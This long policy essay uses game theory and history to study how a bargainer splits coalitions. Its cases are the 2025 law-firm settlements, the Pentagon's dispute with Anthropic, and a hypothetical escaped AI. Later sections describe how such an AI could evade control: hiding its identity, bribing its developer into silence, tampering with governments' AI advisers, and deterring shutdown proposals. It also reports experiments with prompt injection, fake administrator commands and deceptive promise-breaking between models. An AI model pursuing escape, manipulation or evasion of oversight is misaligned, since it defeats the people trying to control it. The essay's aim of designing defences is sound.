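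Eight more firms settled over the next three weeks, before Trump had issued any order against them.

| Date in 2025 | Firm | Free legal work promised |
|---|---|---|
| 20 March | Paul Weiss | 40 million dollars |
| 28 March | Skadden | 100 million |
| 1 April | Willkie Farr & Gallagher | 100 million |
| 2 April | Milbank | 100 million |
| 11 April | Kirkland & Ellis, Latham & Watkins, Simpson Thacher, A&O Shearman | 125 million each |
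| 11 April | Cadwalader | 100 million |

The work was to support causes that the administration favoured. In a letter to Willkie, members of Congress (2025) wrote that the firm had also agreed to change some hiring and personnel policies, and that in return Trump would not issue an order against it.

The later firms all promised more than Paul Weiss. This fits the model of sequential offers, in which each signature weakens those who have not yet signed, but there are other explanations. Kirkland's revenue is more than three times Paul Weiss's, so their pledges were similar as a share of revenue. Milbank is smaller than Paul Weiss but promised more than twice as much, perhaps because the White House had learned what firms would pay. The four firms that A&O Shearman (2025) lists as reaching the 11 April agreement got no discount for settling on the same day.

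Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey sued over Trump's orders. According to WHIO's *Appeals court to hear arguments over Trump's orders*, several said the orders would effectively bankrupt them. Between 2 May and 27 June 2025, four different judges ruled the orders unconstitutional and permanently blocked them. The Justice Department moved to drop its appeals in March 2026, but changed its mind less than 24 hours later. An appeals court heard the cases in May 2026 without saying when it would rule.

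### The Pentagon and the AI companies

Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million but barred the use of its model Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons, which it considered unsafe. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose and would not let a private supplier decide how it conducted operations, as Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* explains.

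On 27 February 2026, after talks had failed, Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, a label the government had historically reserved for foreign adversaries. Military contractors and suppliers would have had to cut their commercial ties with Anthropic, so it stood to lose far more than its own contract.

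The Pentagon was asking other AI companies for similar terms. Elon Musk's xAI accepted them a few days before Anthropic's designation, OpenAI announced an agreement within hours of it, and Google followed in April. OpenAI said its agreement allowed all lawful uses but ruled out domestic mass surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms. Equal terms would have made it harder for the Pentagon to reward one company for undercutting another, but they would not have helped Anthropic if it found them too weak.

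Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had used two different laws to designate it a risk. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the designation under one of these laws was "illegal and baseless". She agreed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, but found that it had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. According to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*, she also pointed out that days before calling Anthropic a risk, Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act to force it to supply its technology.

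The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports the majority's reasoning that the Pentagon could reasonably fear Anthropic would alter Claude to prevent uses the Pentagon considered authorised, and that Anthropic's good intentions made no difference. The dissenting judge wrote that the law doesn't treat a contractor's open enforcement of its restrictions as a supply chain risk.

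Under that ruling, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department, but other agencies may still use it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, with the request still undecided, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

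### Whether the government was dividing the firms

In an open letter that Reece (2026) quotes, some employees of Google and OpenAI accused the Pentagon of "trying to divide each company with fear that the other will give in". They added that this could work only if the companies did not know where the others stood. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reports that more than 200 people had signed by 27 February. Nearly 900 eventually signed.

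The letter's reasoning holds if the companies are in a stag hunt but fails if they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Everyone knew where Anthropic stood because it had said so publicly, so its competitors could tell that a customer was looking for a new supplier.

The Pentagon's agreements may not count as divide and rule in the sense defined earlier. It is normal for a buyer to turn to another supplier, and OpenAI and Google may be better off with their contracts than after a joint refusal. The companies form a coalition only if each would lose more from weaker limits on military AI than it gains from the business. Many of their employees evidently believed the loss would be greater, but the executives who signed apparently did not. The designation is harder to explain as ordinary purchasing because it also threatened Anthropic's sales to other customers. The two courts disagreed about whether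 the government had a legitimate reason for it.

When one law firm settled, it may have left the others more isolated, but it also gave them a chance to attract lawyers and clients who disapproved of the settlement. Much of the harm fell on people outside the profession. The ProPublica reporter Redden found that some of the country's largest firms were refusing both free and paid work for groups that wanted to challenge the government on issues such as police accountability and environmental protection. If those groups count as part of the coalition, the settlements look much more like divide and rule. The government's lawyers would reject that description, since they defend each order as a response to problems at a particular firm.

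### What settling and holding out brought

The law firms that settled tend to earn much of their money from mergers and other corporate deals, whereas those that sued are better known for courtroom work, which is almost all that Susman Godfrey does. A client with a merger awaiting government approval may not want a firm that the president has denounced, and it can hire another the same day. Clients' readiness to leave therefore probably mattered more than the strength of a firm's legal case, although nine settlements and four lawsuits are too few to be sure.

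Settling brought some safety. Trump rescinded the order against Paul Weiss. In November 2026 Kirkland & Ellis disclosed that it had done $11.8 million of free work for the administration, about 9 per cent of its pledge, according to CBS News' *Law firm that reached deal with Trump has provided nearly $12 million* (2026). It had declined some requests without consequences. A year earlier, Kirkland & Ellis (2025) had told members of Congress that it remained "comfortable with the Agreement". House Judiciary Committee Democrats call the same work coerced in *After One Law Firm Reveals Being Coerced into Providing $11.8 Million* (2026), and complain that nine other firms have not answered their questions.

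Settling did not end the requests. Scripps News' *Trump unsuccessfully pressured law firms to work for free* (2026) reports that Trump sought free help with defending his renovation projects in Washington from a firm that had already settled, but did not get it. A firm that can refuse further demands is much safer than Hyderabad was after its first treaty with the East India Company, but this firm may be safer partly because of the rivals that sued. Their victories showed that a new order would probably fail in court.

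The four firms that sued helped one another. Each judge after the first could read the earlier rulings, and one lawyer, Paul Clement, argued for all four on appeal. They also gained from disapproval of the settlements. In June 2025 Damian Williams, formerly the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan, left Paul Weiss, which had settled, for Jenner & Block, which had sued. Hundreds of smaller firms signed a court brief supporting Perkins Coie, but hardly any of the largest did.

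Anthropic got more help from its competitors' employees than from the competitors themselves. Fortune (2026) reports that employees of Google and OpenAI filed a brief on its side, and that OpenAI's head of hardware and robotics resigned over the dispute. Anthropic also had something the government still wanted. Lin noted that officials had kept discussing a possible collaboration on its newer model, Mythos. But Anthropic must defeat two designations, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that it is still in trouble if it defeats only one, because contractors that rely on Claude remain exposed.

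### If an AI approached a cloud company, a chip maker or its developer

A cloud company already rents out server time, so it could give an escaped AI what it needs almost immediately, without anyone else's help. Its executives might not know that the customer was an AI. If they did know and refused, a rival could take the business. A government could order the company to close the account or cut off a datacentre's electricity, but it would first have to find out which account belonged to the AI. In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers, but this would help only if the AI could not fake an identity.

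Chip makers can deliver less on their own. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips but relies on the Taiwanese company TSMC to manufacture them. An AI that made a deal with Nvidia alone could get designs, software and chips already in stock, but a large new supply would take months and need TSMC's cooperation. Governments would have time to notice and could stop shipments through export controls. The AI might do better to buy finished chips through middlemen, as smugglers already do.

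The AI's own developer could give it the most while involving the fewest people. A handful of executives could leave the AI's access in place, let it help train its successor, or keep quiet about its escape. A developer that reports an escape may have to stop work while its rivals carry on. OpenAI paused some of its training after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. If the AI offered faster research in exchange for silence, the developer would consider both the time it would lose in a pause and the chance that a competitor would accept the same offer.

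A government cannot stop a deal it doesn't know about. California requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, but executives who had agreed to keep quiet in return for a deal would already be breaking that law. Staff are a better safeguard because they can resign and talk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies with access like an employee's. These evaluators would be harder to bribe if the developer did not choose or pay them.

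Shared ownership could make it more expensive for an AI to divide some of these companies. Microsoft owns roughly 27 per cent of OpenAI, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*. If Microsoft's deal with an AI reduced OpenAI's value by $100, Microsoft would bear about $27 of the loss and should demand at least that much extra from the AI. Customers and the public would still have no say in the decision.

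### When competitors want to refuse together

Companies that saw the danger might try to agree that none of them would deal with the AI. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, which can include a joint refusal to do business. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against about a hundred Washington, D.C. lawyers who had together stopped taking court-appointed criminal cases until the city raised their fees. The lawyers argued that their boycott was political, but they stood to gain from it financially. In 1982 the Court had protected a boycott of white merchants by black citizens who sought equal rights rather than a commercial advantage.

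Law firms or AI companies that jointly rejected the government's terms could not know which of those precedents a court would follow. Suing or lobbying together would be much safer. A government that benefits from dealing with them separately also has little reason to permit a joint refusal.

The legal argument became urgent on 12 September 2026, when Amodei called on AI companies to slow down and asked for a narrow waiver so they could discuss it. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the idea within hours (Miller, 2026, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). By 7 October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption (Koenig, 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

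An agreement to slow down could look like a cartel's agreement to produce less. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a US law on joint research and production offers only partial protection. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output and helps competition. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge replies that competition economists look at whether an agreement cuts output before considering its purpose. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* quotes both and reports Bergmayer's suggestion that the companies would have been in a stronger legal position if they had agreed on safety procedures and treated any delay as a consequence.

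Officials have not been eager to grant an antitrust exemption. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for one while also seeking new regulation, which could keep smaller competitors out. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* adds that OpenAI's chief lobbyist saw no need for a waiver just to talk about safety. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that subscribers to the four companies' products have already filed a proposed class action against them, alleging that an agreement to slow down would make paid subscriptions less valuable.

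Existing antitrust law would probably allow a company to warn its competitors that an AI has offered a deal. Such a warning resembles sharing technical information about cyber threats, which US authorities said in 2014 was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cautions that the 2014 statement does not necessarily cover agreements about the pace of development or the timing of releases. A promise among companies to refuse to deal with the AI is also legally riskier than a warning, because it limits whom each company will trade with.

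Companies could ask the Justice Department to review a planned agreement and say whether it would sue. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the antitrust authorities promised to answer urgent requests within seven days, but even that may be too slow when an AI is making offers by the hour. A favourable answer also would not stop customers from suing. The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection, because companies that join a government-sponsored voluntary agreement for national defence can cite their participation to defend against antitrust claims. The government would need to have such an agreement ready before an AI escaped.

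A law forbidding every company to trade with an escaped AI would avoid the problem, because each company would be obeying its government rather than a pact with its rivals. But it would protect only companies in countries that passed it, and a government that had made its own deal with the AI would have no reason to do so.

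## What changes when the party making the offers is an AI

A law against trading with an escaped AI works only if sellers can tell when they are dealing with one. The Peshwa knew he was signing with the East India Company, but an AI can write to people under any name. Shulman told Patel that an AI could steal cryptocurrency, as North Korea's government does, and use the money to hire people, including criminals, under false pretences. He didn't think this would be enough by itself, since even tens of billions of stolen dollars would not build a national-scale army.

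Hiding its identity works best for an AI when it makes small purchases. It can rent servers or buy electricity through a fake mining company, and the seller may never learn that the sale weakened a coalition. But a government can't promise to leave an AI alone without knowing that the AI exists. What the AI offers in return can also expose it. A criminal gang might plausibly pay double for server time, but it couldn't plausibly offer a weapon design twenty years ahead of anyone else's. A hidden AI also can't frighten the next seller by pointing to an earlier sale.

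### Many talks at once

Empires had few good envoys, and Cortés relied heavily on one interpreter. An AI with enough computing power could run a separate copy of itself to negotiate with each government in a coalition, and more copies to negotiate with the opposition parties and power companies.

An AI that can run many negotiations at once doesn't necessarily run them well. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested AI sellers that bargained with several buyers in separate private chats. Each buyer had a secret budget, and the seller had too few messages to finish every conversation. Leading general-purpose models tended to fix on the highest early bid without checking whether another buyer would pay more. A model that Liu and colleagues trained with rewards for profit learned to open with high prices and probe the other buyers, and it earned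 substantially more. The seller only had to find the best buyer, so the experiment didn't test whether it could use a deal with one buyer to get better terms from another.

Every approach also risks exposure, which matters to an AI that is still hiding. If each person it contacts has a 10 per cent chance of telling the whole coalition, contacting one person in each of five governments carries a 41 per cent chance that at least one of them tells. Contacting four people in each raises the chance to 88 per cent.

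### A price for each counterpart

An AI that has read a government's messages knows roughly what that government would accept. Suppose freedom is equally likely to be worth 90, 100 or 110 to state A. To be sure of a signature, an AI that doesn't know the true figure has to offer 111, while one that does can offer 1 more than that figure, or 101 on average. The AI gains more by learning which governments would refuse any offer, so that it can avoid approaching them early.

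AI sellers can already adjust their prices without stolen information. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) found that the best sellers opened far above cost and lowered their prices over several rounds, so buyers who resisted more paid less. The paper describes this as price discrimination. Weaker models succeeded only when a wide range of prices was acceptable to both sides.

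The AI might also be advising the government it is bargaining with. The British Resident at Hyderabad had some of this influence, but the Nizam knew whom the Resident worked for. Suppose a ministry in A asks its AI model how many other states are about to sign, and the escaped AI has tampered with that model. A wants 101 if it believes that nobody else will sign, but should accept 31 if the model falsely reports that three others will, so the false report lets the AI offer 70 less.

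Patel asked whether AI might help countries verify one another's intentions. Shulman answered that in the scenario they were discussing, hostile AIs had already subverted every AI system in the world, so none of the AI advisers would really be working for people. In a less extreme case, an AI that had escaped from one company might control no other models, and governments could then compare advice from several of those models.

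### Paying in knowledge

An AI that offers knowledge can give the same design to every state or firm, whereas a kingdom that gives gold to one ally has less left for the next. The AI may therefore have a great deal to offer even if it owns very little. Sharing a cure for a disease doesn't make it less useful to each country, but new weapons no longer give a country a military lead once its rivals have them too.

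Suppose the AI offers the five states a package with both kinds of benefit. The medicine and cheaper energy are worth 25 to each state that signs. The weapons are worth another 20 to a signer for every state that still lacks them. A state that signs alone gets 25 plus four times 20, or 105.

| States that sign | Value of the package to each signatory | What a signatory would get by refusing instead |
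|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105 | 100 |
| 2 | 85 | 80 |
| 3 | 65 | 60 |
| 4 | 45 | 30 |
| 5 | 25 | 10 |

Signing is better than refusing in every row, so all five states sign. Each ends up with 25 instead of the 100 it had when all were free, and the AI has spent almost nothing. The falling value of the weapons doesn't keep the coalition together, because the value of refusing falls too. The promise modelled on Dal Bó's bribe had a similar effect, winning all five states for 55, but here the payment shrinks without the AI having to count signatures.

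The result depends on how much of the package keeps its value. If the medicine and energy were worth only 10, a state that signed alone would get 90, which is less than the 100 it gets by refusing. No state would then gain by signing, no matter how many others did. An AI that could offer only weapons might do worse than one that could also cure diseases.

State A would value the package much more if the AI promised to sell to nobody else. But if each signature is worth 50 to the AI, keeping that promise would mean giving up the 200 it could gain from the other four states. A could also find the promise hard to check, since copying a file involves no physical shipment that a spy could observe. A careful government should therefore value the package at closer to 25 than 105.

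Some of what the AI could offer is scarce, however. Shulman pointed out that better software can speed up every existing chip, while a better chip design helps only once new chips are made. A poor country might need years to build the factories to make them. The AI also needs processors to work as a codebreaker or military planner, so an escaped AI with few servers couldn't work for every government at once.

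### Diplomacy and its imitators

Researchers have used the board game Diplomacy to study how AI systems make and break alliances. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. They negotiate between moves, often in private, and nothing binds them to their promises.

In the board game Diplomacy, an AI's skill at strategy can be mistaken for skill at negotiation. Meta's program Cicero reached human-level play in 2022 by combining a language model with a planning system. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) cites a later analysis that credited Cicero's success mainly to strategy and much less to its messages. Another Meta program, Diplodocus, played a version of the game that forbids messages, and *AI Finds A Way* (2026) quotes a player who thought it had raised the standard of play in that version.

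Duffy and colleagues had ordinary language models play the full game without special training. One of their experiments came close to testing a wedge strategy. They made every other power regard Turkey as an enemy, then told the model playing Turkey to win some of them over in one round of negotiations. They required it to send individual messages and suggested different approaches for different powers. They ran 20 trials of each of six methods and counted a success whenever a power became even slightly less hostile.

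Appeals to reason, fairness and empathy achieved little. Lies succeeded 11 per cent of the time. A fake command from an administrator, ordering the other model to obey Turkey, succeeded 31 per cent of the time and produced much larger shifts. But one small model, Mistral-Small, played all of Turkey's opponents, and nobody had warned it about such tricks. A foreign minister wouldn't obey a message just because it claimed to come from an administrator, but a badly protected AI adviser might.

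The models also broke many promises. Across eight games for each of four models, the average share broken ranged from 35 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51 per cent for Kimi K2. The models broke most of their promises to attack together or support an ally's units, but only 10 to 30 per cent of their promises to stay neutral, perhaps because those usually required them to give up less. Another language model classified the promises as kept or broken, with only moderate reliability. The game they played, Diplomacy, also rewards betrayal, so these rates don't predict how often an AI would cheat a government.

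One model in these tests, OpenAI's o3, stayed on good terms with the other players while its army grew, a useful skill for preventing a hostile coalition. Yet o3 beat Kimi K2 by a clear margin only when neither could send messages. When both could, its margin was small and statistically insignificant. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3 may have been less likely to attack its allies because it was on good terms with them.

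*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) found that human players of Diplomacy gained more supply centres in years when they discussed moves, built rapport or used any of six other tactics. The correlations were modest, between 0.13 and 0.24. They don't show that the tactics caused the gains, since a player who is doing well may have more people to talk to.

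### Bargaining tournaments and votes

The largest test of AI negotiators did not include alliances. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, asked 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for AI agents. The agents conducted about 120,000 negotiations in pairs, over things like the price of a chair or the terms of a lease. All the agents ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model that was already well behind the best models at the time.

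Friendly agents reached more deals, but on worse terms, while forceful agents got better terms. An AI that offers knowledge in exchange might do well to be friendly, because knowledge is free to copy, so the AI can be generous with it.

The agent that claimed the most value cheated by using hidden commands in its messages to make opposing agents reveal their bargaining positions. The other agents rated it among the worst to deal with, which kept it from winning overall. The winner planned carefully before it negotiated and guarded its plans against such commands. It reached a deal 81 per cent of the time and left its counterparts unusually satisfied.

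These deals involved only two parties, so no agreement could hurt a third. *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) comes closer to discriminatory offers. A model played three representatives, each told to get the best result for its own group. One representative chose a plan, and all three voted on it. If the plan failed, every group got a fallback payoff.

In one game, the fallback gave the three groups 41, 42 and 42 points. The second group's representative asked for a compromise that would give them 51, 58 and 60. The first group's representative instead proposed a plan that would give them 77, 33 and 71, which was better than the fallback for the first and third groups but worse for the second. This plan needed every vote, so it failed.

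| Voting rule in GPT-4.1's 12 games with conflicting interests | Offers passed, out of 24 | Effect of the offers that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 15 | One group lost each time |
| Unanimity | 2 | Everyone gained |

The models divided the groups without being told to, because doing so benefited their own group most. They kept trying even when a single veto could stop them, which is poor bargaining. Only 6 of 60 later games with a different model, Qwen3, produced a deal when every vote was needed. The number rose to 31 when Ali showed the proposer how many groups would gain from each plan, but that is only about as many good offers as a proposer would make by picking plans at random.

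The veto protected the weakest group because it could be used to block a deal, but a veto over action against an AI would help the AI.

Ali's proposer was also a member of the group, whereas an escaped AI would be an outsider offering members deals to leave it. Nobody appears to have published an experiment on that. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) says there is almost no research on how language models form coalitions, and its own 2,400 trials concern how stable groups form, not how an outsider breaks them up. *TradeWar* (2026), which simulates trade negotiations between AI agents, warns against using its results to predict real events.

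### Persuading people

The best evidence about people comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). In four experiments, 6,923 people had almost 19,000 text conversations with an AI or a human, without being told which.

In the first three experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to 1,000 pounds. Compared with a chat about something neutral, the debaters moved opinion by about 8 points more and the AI models by about 13 points more. Among people who had opposed the proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending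 on the group of persuaders.

In the fourth experiment, each participant could give part of a real one-pound bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, while Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by about 21 pence.

Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It wrote 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. A government that insisted on short, slow messages might remove much of the advantage, as long as its officials weren't also talking to the AI privately.

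The AI's long answers contained many more factual claims, and the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. Participants could hardly tell when a partner was making things up, but they had only a few minutes, and a ministry with a week could check the claims.

The effects also faded. Among people who answered again, mostly about ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations had disappeared after four and a half months. This would matter to an AI that needed a government to stay loyal for years, but it might not matter to one that needed a quick signature and could use the electricity soon afterward.

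These participants had volunteered for paid surveys and stood to lose at most a pound. A cabinet would be putting its country at risk, and it can consult advisers who disagree with one another and wait before deciding. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that experienced negotiators and politicians might do better against an AI than the persuaders they tested. Participants couldn't ask for anything in return for changing their minds, so the experiments measured persuasion but not bargaining. Shulman himself told Patel that AI propaganda was no "magic weapon", because people often resist persuasion.

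### What works against the AI

An escaped AI depends at first on server farms that a government could find and destroy. Unlike a small state, the AI might have no territory or army to protect it while it negotiates.

Threatening individual copies of an AI might achieve less than threatening a human. Shulman argues that training constantly creates and destroys copies of a model, so the goals that survive training probably don't depend on any one copy. An AI could lose most of its copies and still get what it wanted if a few remained with the equipment to rebuild. A coalition would therefore need to threaten every place where the AI could recover.

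Governments can use AI advisers too, but some advisers will be much easier to fool than others. In one experiment in *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), the estimated effect of deception by GPT-5.4 was 0.37 on Gemma 4, a fairly small open model, and 0.03 on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In another experiment, the effects were 0.50 and 0.22. Shulman's AI would approach countries that are behind in AI, so they might also have the weakest advisers. Their allies could lend them better ones, but a government that distrusts its allies may not want their software involved in cabinet discussions.

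The incidents of 2026, such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, have given governments good reason to distrust an offer from an AI. But as in the earlier example, distrust protects the first state asked to sign much more than it protects a state that expects all the others to sign.

It is also unclear how much general distrust of AI affects people in conversation. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, earlier research has not found that labelling a message as AI-generated makes it less persuasive. Those labels didn't identify the writer as an AI that had escaped from its developer, which would presumably alarm people more. But if governments came to distrust all AI systems equally, they might also ignore an honest AI adviser that told them the rumours about other states signing were false.

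## Treating an offer to one member as an attack on all

A government that distrusts an AI still doesn't know how the other members of its coalition will answer the AI's offers. The members could settle this beforehand by promising to respond together to any separate offer. NATO's members made a similar promise when they agreed to treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all. A promise about offers is harder to keep, because the member that receives an offer stands to gain from accepting it.

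Rulers put their subjects in this position when they rob one group and share the proceeds with another. Research on such rulers suggests when the favoured group might resist anyway.

### A ruler and two groups

*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, by the political scientist Barry Weingast (1997), treats the defence of citizens' rights as a coordination problem. In its model, a ruler can wrong one or both of two groups, and he fails only if both resist. The payoffs below come from a version that the economists Cason and Mui (2012) used in the laboratory for *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*.

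| What happens | Ruler | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ruler leaves both groups alone | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| He robs both, and neither resists | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| He robs A and pays B, and neither resists | 8 | 2 | 9 |
| He robs A and pays B, and only A resists | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| He robs A and pays B, and only B resists | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| He robs one or both, and both resist | 0 | 7 | 7 |

A robbery takes 6 from its victim, but half is wasted, so the ruler gets 3. When he robs only A, he gives 1 of the 3 to B. A group that resists loses 1 whether or not it succeeds.

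If the ruler robs both groups, they are in a stag hunt. Each group gets a payoff of 2 if it gives in, 1 if it resists alone and 7 if both resist. Both giving in and both resisting are stable outcomes, because neither group gains by changing its decision alone. A group should resist if it thinks there is more than a 17 per cent chance that the other will too.

Paying B changes this. B has 9 if it gives in and at most 8 if it resists, so a selfish B never resists. A can work this out, so it gives in too. Joint resistance is no longer stable in a single encounter.

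Weingast's solution relies on the groups facing the ruler year after year. Each group resists any robbery of either group, as long as the other has always done so. If either lets a robbery pass, the ruler robs both every year from then on and nobody resists. B has 7 this year and 8 in each later year if it helps A, or 9 this year and 2 in each later year if it gives in. Helping leaves B 2 worse off now but 6 better off in each later year, so it is worthwhile if B's discount factor is above 0.25. The ruler expects to end up with nothing if he robs anyone, so he leaves both groups alone.

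Acquiescence is stable in the repeated game too. If everyone expects the ruler to rob A every year without resistance, neither group can gain by resisting alone. The outcome therefore depends on what the groups expect of each other.

Agreeing on a clear line in advance can settle those expectations. In *Creating a Self-Stabilizing Constitution*, Jacobi, Mittal and Weingast (2015) argue that a lasting constitution needs *focal points*, which help citizens act together when officials overstep. *An Economic Analysis of Magna Carta* lists clear, public limits on the ruler as the first of three conditions for a self-enforcing constitution.

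Unless the members have agreed in advance to treat a separate offer to one as an attack on all, one member has to decide that the AI has gone too far, tell the others and wait while they argue. This gives the AI time to make one of them a better offer. If all the members recognise the breach at once, they can cut off the AI's electricity the same day.

A publicly known rule against separate deals may also work inside a government. Dragu and Polborn (2013) study officials whose superiors order them to violate human rights. If everyone knows the law, and knows that everyone else knows it, the law can help officials form shared expectations about what their colleagues will do. A secret deal with an AI also needs officials to carry it out, for example by connecting power lines, and they may find it easier to refuse if they expect their colleagues to refuse too.

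### Bribes that nobody sees

In *Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule*, Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier (2004) explain how rulers such as Mobutu in Congo could plunder their countries without facing an effective challenge. In their model, if anyone proposes to remove the ruler, he imposes punitive taxes on them and gives the proceeds to those whose help the challenger needs. In equilibrium, this threat deters everyone from challenging him, so he can exploit them all and may not need to pay anyone.

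In a made-up example, two groups, A and B, each produce 100 a year, and a ruler takes 40 from each. Together, they could remove him and keep everything. If A proposes this, the ruler takes 90 from A, stops taxing B and gives B an extra 10. He still has 80, B has 110 instead of the 100 it would have without him, and A has only 10. If A foresees this, it keeps quiet, and the ruler never has to pay the bribe.

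B should want more than 110 if it cares about the future, because the ruler will go back to taxing it next year. With a discount factor of 0.5, B would want at least 140 to save the ruler, who could pay that by robbing A. With a discount factor of 0.9, B would want at least 460, but the two groups produce only 200 between them, so the ruler would need money from elsewhere. Acemoglu and colleagues find that this kind of rule is more likely when opponents are shortsighted and when the ruler has foreign aid or income from natural resources.

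An escaped AI could use its technology as a divide-and-rule ruler uses foreign aid. It might make no offers until one government proposed a joint shutdown, then attack that government's networks and make an excellent offer to the member whose support the shutdown needed. Ministers who had seen no offers might think the AI was not dividing them, even though none of them would propose a shutdown for fear that it would make such an offer to another member.

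A rule against accepting offers would do little to stop the AI from threatening to punish whichever member proposes a response, because a threat gives no member an offer to refuse. The coalition could instead agree on its response in advance, so that nobody has to propose one. For example, its members could give their grid operators standing orders to cut power to any datacentre that joint inspectors find under the AI's control. The AI would then have no proposer to punish, although it could still try to bribe a government to cancel its order.

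### Testing the model on students

Cason and Mui (2007), in *Communication and Coordination in the Laboratory Collective Resistance Game*, had students play the ruler and the two groups for money. The instructions used neutral wording that didn't mention rulers or robbery. In the sessions described here, 144 students played 50 rounds in groups of three, with new partners each round. In half of these sessions, the two responders could privately tell each other whether they intended to resist. The messages weren't binding, so in theory they should have made no difference if everyone was selfish.

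The 2012 study added 378 students who played repeatedly with the same partners. Some stayed together for 50 rounds, some for eight, and others until an eight-sided die came up 8, which took eight rounds on average. The rates below leave out the first 20 rounds.

| Partners | Joint resistance to robbery of one group, without messages | With messages | Rounds in which the ruler robbed anyone, without messages | With messages |
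|---|---|---|---|---|
| New every round | 7% | 15% | 93% | 75% |
| Same for 50 rounds | 14% | 22% | 67% | 44% |
| Same for 8 rounds | 8% | 16% | 80% | 60% |
| Same until the die ended the game | 10% | 27% | 88% | 53% |

The payoffs help explain why the rulers kept robbing people. A ruler gets 6 for leaving both groups alone, 8 for robbing one if the groups don't resist together, and nothing if they do. In a single round, robbing one group has a higher expected payoff than leaving both alone unless joint resistance is more than 25 per cent likely. Average resistance was below that level in every version except the last one with messages, where it was only just above.

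A ruler who robs both groups gains 12 if the attempt succeeds, so it is worth trying unless joint resistance is more than 50 per cent likely. In the first ten rounds, both groups resisted 69 per cent of such attempts. The students playing the ruler soon learned on their own to divide and rule, and after that more than 95 per cent of robberies had only one victim.

Joint resistance depended most on what the favoured player promised. Both players resisted in fewer than 4 per cent of cases when only the victim had said it would resist, but in 48 to 70 per cent of cases, depending on the version of the game, when both had said so. A coalition might therefore learn more by asking the state with the best offer what it will do than by counting protests from the states left out.

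Repeated play helped less than Weingast's argument suggests. Cason and Mui point out that repetition also lets the ruler punish a favoured player who resists. In the eight-round games where the ruler kept robbing people, the favoured player alone resisted the first robbery in nine cases, and the ruler then turned on that player in eight of them.

Cason and Mui tested the effect of this threat by shuffling the players' labels each round, so that the ruler could not tell who had resisted. Without any messages, favoured players then resisted 30 per cent of the time, up from 13 per cent, and joint resistance rose from 8 to 25 per cent. Governments might similarly be more willing to vote for a response if the AI could not find out who had voted for it. Secrecy matters for their messages too, because rulers in Cason and Mui's 2007 experiment who could read the players' messages used them to choose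 their victims.

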